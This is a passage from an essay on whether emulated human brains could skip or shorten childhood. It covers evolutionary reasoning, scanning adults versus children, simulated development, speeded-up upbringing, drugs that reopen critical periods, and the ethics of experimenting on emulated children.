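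Studying older children who move to a different society could help separate the effects of maturation and experience. A ten-year-old already has a good deal of self-control and knows how norms work. If such children shared like their new neighbors within months, the long delay in younger children would mostly reflect maturation. If they took as many years as children born there, the experience itself would be slow to take effect. Either way, the sharing studies could account for only about the first ten of the twenty years people take to grow up.

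## What an emulated brain could leave out

The argument's last premise is that anything that exists only because of a limit can be dropped without loss once the limit is gone. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to tell which parts of childhood exist only because of a limit, and the answer depends on the kind of emulation.

Schons (2026) reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that no model of any animal's brain yet includes everything an emulation needs. The closest thing to a human emulation simulated 86 billion neurons, with largely guessed wiring, for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed. Schons thinks a first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, though he says this could be decades too early.

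### Asking why evolution kept a trait

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a test for changes to the human body that look like improvements. They compare evolution to a great engineer whose work an amateur should hesitate to alter. Before making a change, one should ask why evolution has not already made it. They accept three kinds of answer:

- The trade-offs have changed. Storing fat protected people from famine, but where food is plentiful it mostly causes disease.
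- Evolution's goals differ from ours. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, so it had no reason to make people as happy or as compassionate as they would like to be.
- Evolution could not get there. It can't make teeth out of diamond. It may also be unable to remove the appendix, because a smaller appendix gets infected more easily and the organ would have to shrink before it disappeared.

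If none of these answers fits, the change probably has a hidden drawback. If one fits, there is less reason for doubt, but the trait may also have evolved for a second reason. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of sleep. Sleeping less uses more energy, which hardly matters to people with enough to eat. But sleep has other functions, so plentiful food doesn't show that people can do without it. Similarly, a biological limit might explain part of the length of childhood even if those years also do something useful.

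Bostrom and Sandberg think that slightly more brain growth in the womb or in infancy might now be beneficial, because Caesarean sections and plentiful food have relaxed two old limits on the newborn's brain. They add that slow maturation was far riskier for our ancestors than it is today. Their reasoning therefore supports a slightly longer period of growth for people now, whereas the argument about emulations supports a shorter one.

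They don't discuss shortening childhood, so applying their test to it is an inference. The risk of dying young created strong selection pressure for a shorter childhood, and the experiments on neurons suggest that childhood could have evolved to be shorter. Since it stayed long, shortening it probably had some disadvantage.

An emulation might have more to learn than a forager did, although the trade-offs may have changed because it has no need to dig up tubers and its neurons don't wear out. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that reading and mathematics matter far more today than they did when the human brain evolved. What evolution selected for is also a poor guide to how much childhood is enough. Twenty years may be enough to produce a successful forager but too few to produce someone who treats strangers as fairly as we would like.

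### Six features of childhood

The table applies the test to six features. The last two columns are inferences from the evidence on human children and artificial learners.

| Feature | Likely cause | Does software remove the cause? | What an emulation might lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of birth | The birth canal, the mother's energy budget, or both | Yes | Little, except perhaps the habit of learning through other people |
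| The child's energy budget | The brain and the growing body compete for food | Yes | Probably little |
| Slow maturation of cells | Slow mitochondria and epigenetic brakes, which may protect neurons or leave time for learning | Yes, if they only protect neurons | Enough experience before the wiring settles |
| Quantity of experience | Language, skills and norms have to come from examples | No | Whatever the missing experience would have taught |
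| Staged order | Different parts of the brain mature at different times | Yes, if an engineer makes them all mature at once | Unclear, since artificial learners rarely needed stages |
| Declining plasticity | It preserves earlier learning and may save energy | Only the need to save energy | Early memories, skills and perhaps values |

The time of birth and the child's energy budget come closest to being by-products of biological constraints. But early helplessness may have become useful. If Kliesch is right that babies learn to rely on other people because they can't reach things for themselves, an infant that could walk on its first day might pay less attention to what adults do.

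Bostrom and Sandberg's test gives conflicting results for the slow maturation of cells. If human neurons mature slowly because they have to last eighty years, an engineer can ignore that reason, since software can replace a damaged neuron from a backup, but if the slowness gives a child time to learn, speeding up maturation would do harm. When plausible explanations conflict, Bostrom and Sandberg advise weighing how likely each one is, looking for more evidence, or abandoning the change. The experiment on mice with faster-maturing brains would provide some of that evidence.

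Under all three of their answers, a brain still needs experience. Better learning methods might reduce the amount needed, but a brain that learned by different rules would not work as a human brain does, so it would not be an emulation in the sense used here. An emulation can avoid repeating the experience only by starting with a brain that has already had it.

### Scanning an adult

A person's language, skills and values are presumably stored in the wiring and chemistry of the brain, so a faithful scan of an adult would include them. The emulation would begin with the results of an ordinary childhood spent in a body and among other people.

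Copies would share that childhood too. A thousand people need 20,000 years of growing up in total, whereas a thousand copies of one scanned adult would need only the twenty years the original person spent. The time saved comes from copying and has nothing to do with the pelvis. The copies would also share the original's faults. If the person grew up without much concern for others, every copy would begin that way.

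All this assumes a scan of one person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. Averaging could destroy what each person had learned. For example, if half the volunteers had learned to drive on the left and half on the right, the averaged emulation would keep to neither side.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine such an emulation, called Emma, built from the brain scans of thousands of people. At first her thinking is so incoherent that she can hardly have beliefs or desires. Her makers adjust her by trial and error, and she goes through the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity before she can think clearly. This is a thought experiment with invented numbers, but an averaged brain could well be adult in size without having had an upbringing, and it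 would then need some substitute for one.

### Scanning a child

A scanned child would keep what it had already learned and would still have to learn the rest. A newborn would have to learn nearly everything, while an eight-year-old would already speak fluently and would be starting to share the way the adults around it do.

A child emulation would also have to mature. Schons lists changes in wiring due to activity among the things any brain emulation must include. Without these changes, an adult emulation could still use what it already knew, at least for a while, but a child emulation would stay a child. The child emulation would also need pruning, myelination and the hormones of puberty, which an adult emulation could do without. A child is therefore probably harder to emulate than an adult, even though its brain is smaller.

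Peter McCluskey's blog post *Childhood's Em* (2016), which he describes as speculative, considers where scans of young brains might come from. Scanning would probably destroy the brain, so he expects most countries to treat scanning a healthy child as murder. The exceptions he considers include aborted fetuses and children who are legally dead. When he wrote the post, Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, seemed to have preserved only one person under 21, a two-year-old. With so few candidates, he points out, a few parents' choices could strongly affect which personalities became common among emulations.

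McCluskey guesses that emulating a late-term fetus would be about as valuable as emulating an adult. This is plausible only for someone prepared to wait for it to develop, because a late-term fetus has few of its eventual neural connections, no language and no idea of a norm. He accepts elsewhere in the post that young emulations would take longer to become productive, but expects them to adapt better to a world of emulations than people who moved there as adults. They would gain that advantage by growing up in such a world, so it is not a reason to skip childhood.

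### Growing a brain from the embryo

A third kind of emulation would start without a scan of any brain. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a forum post whose author calls it very speculative and claims no expertise, proposes simulating the nervous system from its very beginning. The work would go in stages:

1. Use simulated chemistry to build models of proteins.
2. Use the protein models to build models of the structures inside cells, such as mitochondria.
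3. Use those to build models of whole cells, checking each stage against measurements of real ones.
4. Start with an embryo and let the simulated cells divide, move and connect.

The post argues that simulating development from the start may not be much harder than emulating an adult, because a useful emulation has to learn and so must already include the growth and loss of connections. But adult learning changes the connections in an existing brain, while an embryo has to build one. McCluskey, who discusses a similar idea, guesses that the extra cell types alone would make the task two to five times as difficult. He also warns that small errors could build up over successive cell divisions. For example, a 1% error in the same direction at every division would grow to about 49% after 40 divisions.

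An embryo's genes hold too little information to list the brain's connections one by one. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* gives the size of a cell's DNA as 750 megabytes. Schons's figures imply that a human brain has at least 250 trillion synapses. Recording a single yes-or-no fact about each would take over 30 terabytes, about 40,000 times as much as the DNA can hold. A correct simulation of the genes would therefore be only a starting point. The calculation doesn't show how much a child has to learn, because some of the missing detail comes from general rules of growth and some from chance.

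This is the only kind of emulation in which an engineer could choose the time of birth. The simulated fetus could stay in a simulated womb for two more months or another year. A later birth would make little difference to the length of childhood, as with a real baby. The simulation would have to include some experience before birth, since a human fetus can already hear.

After birth, an emulated brain would need a body and people to look after it. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues argue that researchers can draw conclusions about real people from simulated ones only if the two are alike in five respects: how their minds control what they do, their surroundings and bodily experience, their personal and evolutionary history, their society and culture, and their institutions. They think present technology falls far short. For instance, most simulated worlds concentrate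 on how things look, whereas human skin alone has four kinds of sensor for pressure and stretching. In a survey they cite, many of the 82 roboticists saw a significant gap between simulators and the real world, and some thought it was too large for robots to be tested in simulation.

Kugele and colleagues assume that thinking depends on having a body and acting in the world, which not everyone accepts. Their paper is about using simulated people in research, so it is an inference that an emulated child would need the same things to grow up normally. But the child would need other people even if thinking does not depend on a body, since a child raised without them could not learn any society's norms.

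A comment on the scanless proposal makes the related point that many values come from dealing with the world through a body. People value life partly because death is permanent. Emulations that started and deleted copies of themselves every day might think about death differently. This is speculation, but it suggests that human caregivers may not be enough for a child if the rest of its world is unlike ours.

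### A childhood at 100 times normal speed

If fast enough computers existed, an emulated child could grow up in far fewer calendar years. The table shows how long this would take at different speeds. The last column shows how long the wait would seem to the child when a person at ordinary speed takes one second to reply.

| Speed | Clock time for 20 years of childhood | Clock time for one of the child's days | Wait for a one-second reply |
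|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 years | 24 hours | 1 second |
| 10 times | 2 years | 2.4 hours | 10 seconds |
| 100 times | 73 days | 14.4 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 days | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes 40 seconds |

Running the whole emulation faster would shorten childhood only for people watching from outside. At 100 times normal speed, they would see the child grow up in ten weeks, but the child would still live through twenty years. It would also have the usual amount of experience at each stage of development, whereas a child whose neurons alone matured faster would have less.

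The number of interactions would stay the same too. Suppose a child has an exchange with another person every two minutes for twelve hours a day. That adds up to 360 exchanges a day and about 1.3 million by age ten. At 100 times normal speed, the first ten years would take 36.5 days of real time, so caregivers would have to manage 25 exchanges a minute, day and night.

People at ordinary speed could not do this. To the child, someone speaking at 150 words a minute would seem to say one word every 40 seconds. A baby that smiled would wait more than a minute and a half for a smile in return. Recordings played at the right speed could not respond to the child. Watching also seems a poor substitute for taking part, judging by the deaf adults in Nicaragua who watched other people all their lives without a shared language.

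The caregivers would therefore have to run as fast as the child. Unless a program could take their place, they would have to be adult emulations, so someone would have to emulate adults before bringing up a child this way. The job would last twenty years for them too. The computers would have to run the child, its caregivers and its friends for the full period, so the total amount of computing would not shrink.

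The child's world would also have to speed up. A ball dropped from one meter takes nearly half a second to land, but to this child it would seem to take 45 seconds, so learning to catch with a robot body would be hopeless. A simulated world could run at the right speed, but then everything the child learned would depend on how good the simulation was.

Such a child might also grow up out of step with the society it was meant to join. The outside world would hardly change during the ten weeks of its childhood, but the fast emulations around it would live through a generation. The child would learn the norms of those emulations, however much they had changed by then.

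These speeds are far beyond anything possible now. The largest simulation reached 1/120th of normal speed, at which a twenty-year childhood would take 2,400 years. Running that childhood at 100 times normal speed would require a simulation that is 12,000 times as fast and far more detailed.

### Making an adult emulation more like a child

The owner of an adult emulation might want to restore the plasticity of a child's brain, for example so that the emulation could learn a language like a native speaker or adapt to a very different world. Experiments suggest that drugs can reopen some sensitive periods.

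Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, studied this critical period in mice. Young mice learn to prefer bedding that they associate with the company of other mice, but adults normally don't. The researchers gave adults a single dose of a drug, then tested them two days or several weeks later. The entry for MDMA comes from the team's earlier work.

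| Drug | Adults still learned like young mice after | No longer did so after |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 2 days | 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| LSD | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 4 weeks | Not known |

Salt water had no such effect. In mice that received the drugs, oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behavior, could again weaken certain connections in a reward region. The drugs did not make the brain more changeable overall, because these mice learned to associate cocaine with reward no more strongly than usual. An engineer therefore could not turn up plasticity with a single setting, and there may be many sensitive periods, each with its own controls.

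There is less evidence from people. *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (Gervain, Vines and colleagues, 2013) tested whether valproate, a drug for epilepsy and mood disorders, could help adults learn to name musical notes without a reference note. People who can do this nearly always started music lessons early in childhood, and no adult is known to have learned it. Valproate blocks an enzyme that acts as an epigenetic brake on learning.

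The trial gave 24 young men either valproate or a placebo for about two weeks, without telling them which. In the second week, they watched videos that taught them to link six notes with people's names. They then heard 18 piano tones and picked the name for each. Those on valproate did significantly better than those on the placebo. Most of the men later repeated the experiment with the other treatment and new notes, but Gervain's team expected the first round of learning to interfere with the second. The main comparison therefore uses 11 men who took valproate and 12 who took the placebo. Their improvement on six notes also falls far short of absolute pitch.

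Neither experiment shows that adults can regain the plasticity with which children take up values, since a preference for one kind of bedding and a good ear are not values. If adults can regain it, the values they already have could be at risk. The neuroscientist Takao Hensch, a member of Gervain's team, told NPR in 2014 that critical periods evolved for a reason. He said that people match their brains to the language and culture they grow up in, and that reopening the period could erase part of the identity they formed.

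According to *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, MDMA reopened the sensitive period in mice only if they received it in company. *Filtering the noise*, a 2026 paper that proposes a theory of mental illness, suggests that experiences during and just after such treatment may shape how the brain rewires itself. If the same holds for an adult emulation, renewed plasticity might do little harm among kind people, but a dishonest owner could use it to replace the emulation's values.

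Continued practice may reduce the risk. Language models trained on a second language kept the first if their training continued to include it, and an emulation might similarly keep its old values by continuing to act on them among people who share them. An engineer could also restore plasticity only in the regions needed for a new skill, though values depend on many regions and nobody knows which ones would be safe to change.

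An emulation also has a backup, a protection that people lack. If the change went wrong, someone could restart the earlier version. But the changed person might be content with their new values and refuse to be replaced. Restoring the backup would then mean deleting someone who wanted to go on living, and somebody would have to decide which version could better judge the change.

### The case against experimenting on emulated children

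Emulated children would let researchers separate the effect of age from the effect of experience, which is hardly ever possible with ordinary children. Researchers could start two copies of the same infant, raise one in a loving family and keep the other alone for ten years, then give both the same number of years in company. If emulations can suffer, this would be as cruel as doing the same to any other child.

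Many of the wrongs that Bradley and Saad describe in Emma's case would also apply to children, though they do not discuss them. Parents usually plan to love a child and promote its happiness for its own sake, whereas Emma's makers create her to be useful, knowing that the process will harm her. They delete unsatisfactory versions, cause her pain to correct her, and erase beliefs they dislike. They also limit her abilities so that she stays easy to control. An owner who stopped an emulated child's development at twelve because twelve-year-olds were obedient would be doing something similar.

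The number of failures makes the objection more serious. One advantage of emulated embryos, according to McCluskey, is that researchers could create many of them and test ideas until they found a model that worked. Some of the failures would stop developing early, before they had a brain that could feel anything. Others might seem healthy for years before showing a fault in how they formed memories or friendships. Each of those could be a disabled or unhappy child created for a test.

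The experiments could not be defended on the grounds that the children who came out well would have good lives and would not otherwise exist, because those good lives could not compensate the earlier versions. Bradley and Saad answer a similar defense of Emma's treatment by arguing that a benefit to one individual does not make up for a wrong done to another. The makers could not plead self-defense either, since an early version that can barely think threatens nobody.

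These objections depend on emulations being conscious or having interests for some other reason. Bradley and Saad stipulate this for Emma, but it is uncertain for real emulations. Still, a close copy of a child's brain would behave as if it were in pain whenever a child would be, and researchers who assumed it felt nothing could be making a terrible mistake.

Emulating simpler animals first would prevent some of the failures. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* recommends starting with roundworms and matching simulated embryos to real ones before letting any develop further. This could reveal errors in how cells grow and connect, but not whether a child would learn to keep a promise, because worms and mice never do. Eventually, researchers would have to start a human childhood without knowing how it would turn out. They would then have obligations to the child for twenty years, even if they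 had already learned what they wanted to know.
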